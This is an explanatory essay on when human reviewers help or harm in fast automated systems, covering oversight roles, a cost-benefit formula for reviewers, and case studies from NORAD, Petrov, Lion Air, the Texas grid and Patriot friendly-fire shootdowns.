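# Human reviewers in fast automated systems: when they help and when they harm

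## What does a human reviewer do in a fast automated system, and how can we tell whether it helps?

A human reviewer is a person who can approve, stop or reverse what an automated system does. Militaries have reviewers oversee missile-warning networks and air-defence batteries, airlines have them oversee autopilots, and hospitals have them oversee prescribing software. Software companies now do the same with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a browser. Many of these systems act faster than a person can think. The reviewer is there because the system will sometimes be wrong, and some of its mistakes are hard or impossible to undo.

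*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires providers of high-risk systems to let the people overseeing them disregard, override or reverse an output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or similar control. (An override is a person's decision to act against what the system recommends or does.) Having these powers does not guarantee that a person will use them well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judges its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a person with a stop button may help a great deal, make no difference, or make things worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) likewise argues that the presence of an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight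 of agents, whose users now double as their overseers.

### Three roles for the reviewer

Under **approval before action**, often called "human in the loop", the system waits until a person says yes. For example, a banking app might hold a large transfer until the account holder confirms it. An AI agent might show its user a permission prompt, a message asking the user to approve one action, before it deletes a file.

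Under **watching and interrupting**, or "human on the loop", the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. A driver using cruise control with a foot near the brake is in this position.

**Correcting afterwards** means that a person finds and reverses the system's mistakes after it has acted, as when someone finds a genuine message in the spam folder and moves it to the inbox.

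These roles differ in what happens if the reviewer does not respond. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, reproduce a ten-step ladder of automation from the engineer Thomas Sheridan that shows the difference. At step five, the machine carries out its suggestion only if the supervisor approves. At step six, it goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes it within a limited time. At step seven, it acts and then informs the supervisor, who can only repair what it did. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think that talk of "loops" hides this difference. They define humanwashing as using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without showing that the human has any effect on it.

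American weapons policy makes a similar distinction. In the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but its operator can stop the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A system's label may not match how it is used, though. The arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". But *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) reports that, according to Anduril's chief executive, the operator must still decide whether each strike goes ahead.

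Each role has its own weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of every decision as the strongest control but also the slowest, and finds that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Watching the system preserves its speed, but reviewers' attention fades. Later review of overall performance scales well, but reviewers find individual harms late.

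Three terms describe ways that human reviewers fail. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system raises no alert, instead of checking other evidence. Vigilance decrement means that people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them. Alert fatigue is the growing tendency to dismiss warnings when most of them prove irrelevant. One remedy for dismissal is a hard stop, an alert that blocks the user from proceeding instead of letting them click it away.

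Even a fully alert reviewer needs enough time to notice a problem, decide and act before harm occurs. The time budget is the time available compared with the time the reviewer needs. If that budget is too short, designers can instead use an automatic stop, a halt that the system triggers by a fixed rule with no human decision. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, cites this kind of reason for not giving humans the task of collision detection.

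### Better than the machine, or better than the person?

Suppose a machine and a person both judge whether a payment is fraudulent, and the person has the final say. To tell whether the pairing helps, we need to know how each would have done alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sets out the eight ways a case can go. The last two columns below show what the pairing changed in each.

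| Person's own judgement | Machine's output | Final decision | Compared with the machine alone | Compared with the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | no change | no change |
| wrong | wrong | right | helps | helps |
| wrong | right | wrong | harms | no change |
| wrong | right | right | no change | helps |
| right | wrong | wrong | no change | harms |
| right | wrong | right | helps | no change |
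| right | right | wrong | harms | harms |
| right | right | right | no change | no change |

A reviewer and a machine together are more accurate than the machine alone only if the reviewer corrects wrong outputs more often than they overturn right ones. They are more accurate than the reviewer alone only if the machine's advice corrects more of the reviewer's judgements than it spoils. An arrangement can easily meet just one of these conditions.

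In experiments, people working with AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever is better alone, the person or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by g = 0.53, where g is the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combination scored 0.35 below the better of the two. An earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), dealt mostly with older kinds of AI and found a similar pattern, with combinations scoring 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below the better of the two.

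*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that on one task from the earlier set, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the person with the AI 69%, and the person alone 55%. A manager who compares the person with the AI to the person alone will call the arrangement a success, but will have reason to question the person's role after seeing that the AI was more accurate alone.

The relative skill of the person and the AI explains part of the pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 data, people and AI together beat the better of the two by 0.46 when the person was stronger and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Malone's explanation to MIT Sloan was that a person who is better at the task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

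The results behind these averages varied enormously between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the few studies that tested the AI alone may not resemble the rest. The experiments also measured outcomes such as accuracy, speed and creative quality, whereas a safety reviewer is there to stop a rare and serious mistake. Such a reviewer could lower average accuracy a little and still be well worth having if the mistakes prevented do far more harm than the mistakes introduced, so judging whether the reviewer helps requires weighing the harm from each error as well as counting errors.

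### Putting a value on the reviewer

Six quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- p is the base rate, the share of all reviewed actions that are in fact harmful.
- h is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops.
- f is the false-stop rate. A false stop means stopping an action that was harmless or right, and f is the share of such actions that the reviewer stops.
- L is the loss from a harmful action that goes through.
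- C is the cost of a false stop.
- K is the cost of review and delay for each action, whatever the verdict.

Compared with letting the machine run alone, the reviewer's value per action is

value = p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·C − K

The product p·h·L is the average loss the reviewer prevents per action. The remaining terms are the losses from the good actions the reviewer stops and from the time review takes.

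Suppose a system performs 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful (p = 0.001). The reviewer catches half of the harmful actions (h = 0.5) and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones (f = 0.01). The reviewer therefore averts five harms and stops about 100 harmless actions. About 20 in every 21 stops are mistakes, even though the reviewer judges harmless actions correctly 99% of the time.

The value over the whole batch is 5L − 99.9C − 10,000K. If review were free, the reviewer would be worth having whenever a harmful action cost more than about 20 times as much as a false stop. But review is rarely free, and at $60 an hour, a one-minute look at each action costs $1, or $10,000 for the batch.

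| Loss from a harmful action (L) | Cost of a false stop (C) | Cost of each review (K) | Value over 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | $1 | −$14,990 |
| $10,000 | $100 | $1 | +$30,010 |
| $10,000 | $100 | $5 | −$9,990 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $1 | −$59,900 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $5 | +$4,850,100 |

If a false stop costs $100 and a review costs $1, the break-even loss is just under $4,000. When the loss is smaller, the machine does better without a reviewer, even counting its errors.

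The base rate of harmful actions matters as much as the reviewer's skill. With h and f unchanged and K ignored, if 100 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, review is worthwhile when a harmful action is at least about twice as bad as a false stop. If only one is harmful, it must be about 200 times as bad. Review is therefore harder to justify for a safer machine, unless the remaining errors are very bad.

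Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until they seem strong enough to justify stepping in. A reviewer who acts on weaker cues catches more harmful actions but also wrongly stops more harmless ones, so h and f rise together. Suppose a more suspicious reviewer catches eight of the ten harmful actions but wrongly stops 5% of the others. That is three more catches and about 400 more false stops, which is worthwhile only if a harmful action does at least 133 times as much damage as a false stop.

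C should not be treated as zero, as if every stop were "erring on the side of caution". Even the Department of Defense directive on weapons describes minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it expressly excludes reducing the risk by never engaging.

What goes into the formula depends on which of the three roles the reviewer has. If the reviewer approves actions in advance, every action has to wait, so K includes the delay. A watcher doesn't cause this delay, but some damage may occur before the stop, so L should cover only the part still avoidable at that moment. If the reviewer corrects actions afterwards, L covers only what a reversal can recover, which is nearly everything for a misfiled email and nothing for a missile that has hit its target.

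The formula also treats p, h and f as fixed, but they vary. People tend to miss a larger share of harmful cases when those cases are rare. Having a reviewer may raise p. Wilson and colleagues cite the researcher Ben Green, who argues that rules requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm.

### Why famous cases mislead

Good estimates of these quantities are scarce for the systems where mistakes would be worst, and people often argue about reviewers from famous cases instead. In the invented batch of 10,000 actions, investigators write long reports about the five harmful actions that get through, while the five catches may get only a line in a log. The 100 false stops look like ordinary delays, and nobody writes up the 9,890 harmless actions that the reviewer rightly let pass. Someone who read only the investigations would put this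 reviewer's catch rate at zero. Stories of dramatic saves can make reviewers look better than they are, because people retell the story of the officer who overruled a false alarm and forget the many who overruled a true one and did little harm.

Hindsight also makes it harder to judge a reviewer's decisions from an accident report. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more probable than people who did not, even when told to ignore what they knew. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Whatever its size, the reader of an accident report has an advantage over the reviewer, because the reader knows which of the warnings on the screen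 was real.

The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the reviewer. When a reviewer blocks a bad action, another barrier, such as a second check an hour later, might have caught it too. If so, crediting the reviewer with all of L overstates the value of the review, which may be zero.

Researchers can address this directly with randomised trials, in which they assign cases by chance to the machine alone, the person alone or the two together. This lets them measure both baselines along with h and f. The estimates are imprecise when harms are rare. If a trial of 10,000 actions contains ten harmful ones and the reviewer catches five, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 19% to 81%. Researchers can plant extra harmful cases to narrow the interval, but a higher base rate may make reviewers more alert than they would be at work. Researchers also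 cannot run such a trial with real missile warnings.

A natural experiment uses a change that somebody made for reasons other than research. For example, one hospital might turn a dismissible alert into a hard stop in March, and a similar hospital might do the same in September. Comparing the two over the summer gives an estimate of the hard stop's effect under real conditions, provided that nothing else important changed in only one of them.

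Accident reports cannot show how often things go wrong, because they leave out all the occasions when nothing did. They are more useful for showing how an accident happened, including what the display showed, what the operator believed and how many seconds passed before anyone acted. A single well-documented case can also disprove a general claim, such as that a trained crew would never fire on a friendly aircraft. Investigators can often establish from logs and testimony what the person knew and how long the person had. They usually have to infer what the machine would have done unattended from its design, the other safeguards around it and similar incidents in which nobody was monitoring it.

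## When has a human supervisor prevented a disaster?

The best-documented rescues by human supervisors come from missile warning, aviation and the power grid. In some of them, other safeguards might have prevented the disaster even if the person had not acted. In the most informative case, two crews flew the same aircraft with the same fault a day apart, and only one crew survived.

### False missile warnings at NORAD, 1979 and 1980

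The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from satellites that detected the heat of missile engines and from radars that tracked missiles in flight. Its computers sent an analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's, a backup in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. Those posts also received some of the satellite and radar data directly, so their officers could compare NORAD's analysis with it.

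US missile warning officers regularly had to assess doubtful signals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counted 3,703 routine conferences between the command posts from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. It listed four threat assessment conferences, the next level up, which brought in senior commanders. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the highest level, which includes the president.

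Officials had little time to tell a real attack from a false alarm. A land-based Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine could take far less. In October 1979 a falling rocket body set off a false radar warning of a submarine launch off Oregon, and the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom later described wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

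A month later, on 9 November, a test simulation of an attack got into NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the episode to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting no missiles. By Brown's account, they determined that the alarm was false in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts it at eight. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force that four months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact fault.

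The next year, a failing chip caused false missile warnings. Shortly before 2:30 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but about two minutes after the first signal SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. The chip, worth less than 50 cents, was putting twos in place of zeros in the filler messages that NORAD sent continuously to check its lines.

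Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give the officers' reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Brown's memo on the June alarms, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), adds that the direct sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the officers suspected a false alarm from the start.

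The alert continued regardless. Fourteen minutes in, the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference, and ten minutes later upgraded it to a threat assessment conference. The upgrade triggered the launch procedure for the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off. Hart and Goldwater say that the officer upgraded the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The nuclear-weapons researcher Pavel Podvig calls that explanation "way too generous". His *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night from partly conflicting accounts and argues that the officers followed their checklists over what they already knew. Three days later, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, the false missiles reappeared, and SAC sent its crews to the bombers again.

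SAC's instructions partly explain this. Its duty officer was supposed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After June, the officer was supposed to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's analysis first in most conditions. NORAD also gave its own staff a display of what it was transmitting to the other posts, which they previously couldn't see.

How much did the officers prevent? No American missile would have launched on the computer's signal alone. If the officers had believed their displays, the next step was to bring in Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to the former White House aide Robert Gates. Gates also tells of a night when Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was a minute away from calling the president about 2,200 incoming missiles when word came that other warning systems showed nothing. (The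 National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, while Podvig connects the famous call with June 1980.)

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, according to the National Security Archive. He thought that if a false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, more nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. That seems right, so the officers' calm in 1979 and 1980 is weak evidence of how the same people would have behaved in 1962.

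These alarms also cannot show that the officers were good at telling true warnings from false ones, because an officer who dismissed every warning of a mass attack without looking would have been right every time. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one, and the senators asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

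### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a person overruling a machine. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was in command at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Tensions were high because Soviet air defences had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The computer reported the launch of one American missile and then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

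Petrov had less evidence than the officers at SAC and the Pentagon. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They also checked the satellite's images and saw no launches, but Chatham House, a British think tank, attributes this to poor weather, in which case the images proved little. Ground radar showed no missiles either, though Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that radar would not have detected them until some minutes later.

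Petrov relied largely on background knowledge. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He knew the military had rushed the satellites into service, and he had spent several weeks debugging their main computer. The alert's high reliability rating also made him suspicious, because he doubted that such a high rating could be accurate under those conditions. Chatham House puts the time for checks at eight to 15 minutes. Petrov reported a false alarm, and later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were 50/50.

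Petrov was right that the alarm was false. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors. The sun, the base and the satellite happened to line up that night, close to the autumn equinox.

Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) gives good reasons to doubt the popular story that Petrov's report prevented a nuclear war. At least three command centres ranked above Petrov's: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. The alarm seems to have reached them automatically, and Podvig finds no evidence that any of them was ready to treat it as real. Even if they had treated it as real, they could have asked the country's leaders only for a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible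 to transmit a launch order but does not launch anything. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, typically the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

Earlier errors roughly fit this account. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme during an official's visit without telling headquarters. The resulting warning of a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. Nobody began the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

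Chatham House argues that the 1983 alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation. But it also accepts that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch on warning alone, which makes its view harder to defend. Podvig's account is more convincing because he follows the procedure step by step. However, he has few documents and relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Frightened leaders also might not have followed the written procedure.

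Petrov's decision was still admirable, because he could not know what the people above him would do. But the chance that they would have caught the error affects how much credit his position in the chain deserves. If, for illustration, the higher command centres would have caught it 99 times in 100, his report removed the remaining 1% of the risk. That reduction is still worth a great deal when the possible loss is a nuclear war, but he would not have been the only safeguard.

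### Two Lion Air flights, October 2018

The pilots of Lion Air's Boeing 737 MAX had to stop an automatic function that was already acting, called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. A pilot could counter it with a thumb switch on the control column, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS would start again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, the crew had to cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches between the seats. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

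On 28 October 2018 the aircraft left Bali for Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators, the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain compared the instruments, worked out that the fault was on the left side, and gave control to the first officer. The nose kept trying to drop. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them deal with the problem. The captain cut the power to the stabiliser motor, restored it, saw the trouble return, and cut the power again. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand all the way to Jakarta.

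The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft, as Lion Air Flight 610. The false stall warning and the nose-down movements returned. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The crew never used the cut-out switches. About 12 minutes after take-off the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

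After a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's reliance on pilots in its safety case. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), included recommendations stating that Boeing had "assumed immediate and appropriate pilot corrective actions". According to an internal Boeing document that emerged during the congressional inquiry, pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, and a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic.

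Those assumptions were that pilots would face the unwanted movement on its own. In the accident flights, it came with a shaking control column, disagreeing instruments and several alerts, each of which might call for a different checklist. The NTSB found that the pilots did not immediately respond to this combination with the right procedure. Aerospace America notes that Boeing had not tested pilots' responses with all the alerts present before the aircraft entered service. Federal guidance had allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions and gave no clear direction on how multiple alerts might affect pilots.

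The NTSB criticised the design process and stressed that it was leaving analysis of the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations. In terms of the formula for a reviewer's value, Boeing had assumed a catch rate close to 100% without measuring it under the conditions pilots would face.

### The Texas grid, February 2021

North American power grids run at 60 hertz. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls, and if it stays low, protective relays disconnect power stations to save them from damage. Losing those stations deepens the shortage, so a grid can collapse within minutes. Operators can prevent this by cutting off some customers, which they call load shedding.

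Early on 15 February 2021, extreme cold was shutting down power stations and gas supplies across Texas. Operators at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, began ordering power cuts at about 1:20 a.m. Half an hour later, the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. According to a joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, nine minutes below that level would have disconnected about 17,000 more megawatts of generation. The operators kept ordering cuts, which totalled about 10,500 megawatts by around 2 a.m. The frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz after four minutes and 23 seconds.

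The grid also had relays that would automatically cut off a set share of customers if the frequency fell to 59.3 hertz. That night the frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, low enough to start the power stations' nine-minute timers but not to trigger the relays. Without the operators, the frequency might have stayed between those two thresholds until the power stations disconnected. It might also have kept falling until the relays cut off customers, which might have saved the grid without anyone's help. The operators' action was therefore probably important, but we cannot be sure that it alone prevented a collapse.

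It also did great harm. At the peak, ERCOT had ordered 20,000 megawatts of cuts. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and the state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from the cold. A full collapse would have been worse, because restarting a dead grid can take weeks.

### What explains the successes?

Four things may explain why the reviewers prevented disaster: they had information that did not come from the machine, they could wait without causing much harm, they had rehearsed what to do, and they had the authority to do it.

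| Case | Independent information | Cheap to wait? | Rehearsed response | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979–80 | Strong: direct satellite and radar data | Yes | Yes, but it prolonged the alert | To dismiss the alarm |
| Petrov, 1983 | Weak: no visible launch, nothing yet on radar | Fairly | None that fitted | Only to report a judgement |
| Lion Air, 28 October | Good: a second set of instruments | No | Yes, and the crew used it | Full |
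| Lion Air, 29 October | The same | No | Yes, but the crew did not use it | Full |
| Texas, 2021 | Strong: measured frequency | No | Yes | Full |

Independent information seems to be the best explanation for why some supervisors prevented disasters. The American officers dismissed the false missile warning mainly because they could see the sensor data for themselves. A second officer checking only NORAD's analysis would have seen the same false numbers. But the information also has to be usable. Both Lion Air crews had working instruments on the first officer's side and could see the wheel beside their seats turning as the stabiliser moved, but only one crew used these clues to take the right action in time.

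Waiting carried little risk in the missile cases, because SAC's crews could sit in their bombers with the engines running and do nothing irreversible. Similarly, when a volunteer software maintainer refuses an AI agent's code, nothing changes until the maintainer accepts it. In Texas, waiting was dangerous. The Lion Air captain could gain a few seconds at a time with the thumb switch, but each correction only postponed the next nose-down push. A reviewer's job is therefore much easier when waiting is low-risk, but that cannot explain every success.

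Rehearsal helped in some cases and hindered in others. The Texas operators' standard procedure for shedding load fitted the emergency exactly. At the Pentagon and SAC, the rehearsed steps kept the alert going after the officers had stopped believing in it. Petrov helped by departing from what the computer's top reliability rating seemed to require. A drill helps most when the reviewer can recognise the situation it was written for, which the second Lion Air crew apparently could not do.

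Authority seems necessary for any rescue that requires action, but it does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. The captain of Flight 610 had all the authority he needed to cut off the motor, and air-defence crews who shot down friendly aircraft had full authority to hold fire. Petrov, who made the right decision, had the least authority of anyone in the table.

These five cases were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot settle which of these conditions matters most. They do show that a case's fame is a poor guide to how much the person mattered. Petrov's case is the best known, but his alarm would have had to pass through several more layers of people before any launch. The Lion Air flight of 28 October is the clearest rescue, because the next day's flight had the same fault, nobody cut it off, and the plane crashed.

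That comparison also shows how much depended on chance. Nobody had put the third pilot in the cockpit as a safeguard, but that pilot happened to be free to watch while the other two struggled with the controls and the checklists. The crews also differed in other ways, so the two flights were not a controlled experiment.

According to the preliminary investigation, the crew of the flight that crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 used the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Of the three flights known to have had this fault, one landed safely. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the crews' catch rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

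After landing in Jakarta, the successful crew's captain recorded the disagreeing instruments in the maintenance log but did not mention the constantly shaking control column or the use of the cut-out switches. The engineers worked on the logged faults and released the aircraft, and the next crew took off without knowing that the switches had saved the previous flight.

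## Why have air-defence crews shot down friendly and civilian aircraft?

Air-defence crews often cannot wait as safely as the missile-warning officers of 1979 and 1980 could, because holding fire on a real missile may also kill people. In the formula for a reviewer's value, the harmful action is firing on a friendly or civilian aircraft, and a false stop is letting an enemy missile through, which may do as much harm or more.

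### How Patriot works

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station with two operators. The radar follows each object in the sky, and the computer classifies it from its flight path and other characteristics. The computer also uses Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically answers. The operators see the result as a symbol on a screen. They can select a symbol to see more data, such as the object's speed.

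Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the crew watches and interrupts instead of approving each launch beforehand. In either mode, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard. That earlier system was built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the computer could safely treat almost anything it detected as hostile. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

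In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each step of an interception. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* says that soldiers had no role in firing decisions early in the air war. Stray signals from friendly radar aircraft and jamming equipment then produced false targets, and units switched to manual engagement. The switch did not last. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes the Patriot system as intercepting ballistic missiles automatically, with operators monitoring, in both the 1991 and 2003 wars.

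The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the 30 days of major combat in Iraq in 2003, but only nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If the computers had mislabelled one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, they would have produced about 41 false missile symbols and nine real ones. A crew that trusted the symbols would have been wrong about four times in five.

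### The British Tornado, 22 March 2003

A Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Programmers had written those criteria to cover missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

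The crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment interrogated the Tornado and got no answer. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, and the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had responded at any point during the mission. The battery could check the encrypted IFF mode but had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

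The crew had about one minute to decide. (The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from the computer's classification of the Tornado to its destruction at three minutes.) They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, also found that the crew had followed the rules. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's investigators found no negligence.

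### The American F-16, 24 March 2003

The next day, a Patriot battery's radar south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the crew had taken cover and left the system on automatic.

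Nobody has settled whether the Patriot battery was about to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* says the battery was preparing to launch and the F-16 pilot averted disaster by shooting first. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a less reliable source, suggests the software had picked up the F-16's IFF signal. If so, the unattended system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the pilot had misidentified the battery. The pilot had good reason to be nervous. The military analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, describes allied aircrews manoeuvring hard and calling controllers for help when Patriot radars locked on to them.

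The incident also gives some idea of what the crew that shot down the Tornado would have risked by waiting. They thought an anti-radiation missile was coming, and when a real one hit a Patriot battery a day later, it damaged only the radar. This was partly luck, since the second crew had taken cover. Still, a battery defending only itself can accept more risk than one protecting thousands of troops from a chemical warhead.

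### The American F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Patriot could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", but because the battery was still in automatic mode, doing so could trigger a launch.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, destroying a Navy F/A-18 and killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

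*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion before the shooting, relies partly on unnamed Army sources. They said that this track looked more convincing than earlier false ones. Several batteries were tracking it, and its predicted point of impact was the position of the battery that fired. The crew had only seconds, and the missiles launched before anyone checked the available data on whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The agreement between batteries was weaker evidence than it looked, because they used the same kind of radar and software and could share the same fault.

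Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures. Hawley instead says that radar interference had created a track where there was no missile. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached, found no missile, and homed in on the F/A-18. The difference matters for prevention because a working IFF can correct the label on a real aircraft, but not on a false track, which has no transponder to reply. Riggs says the battalion's data recorders were broken, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible.

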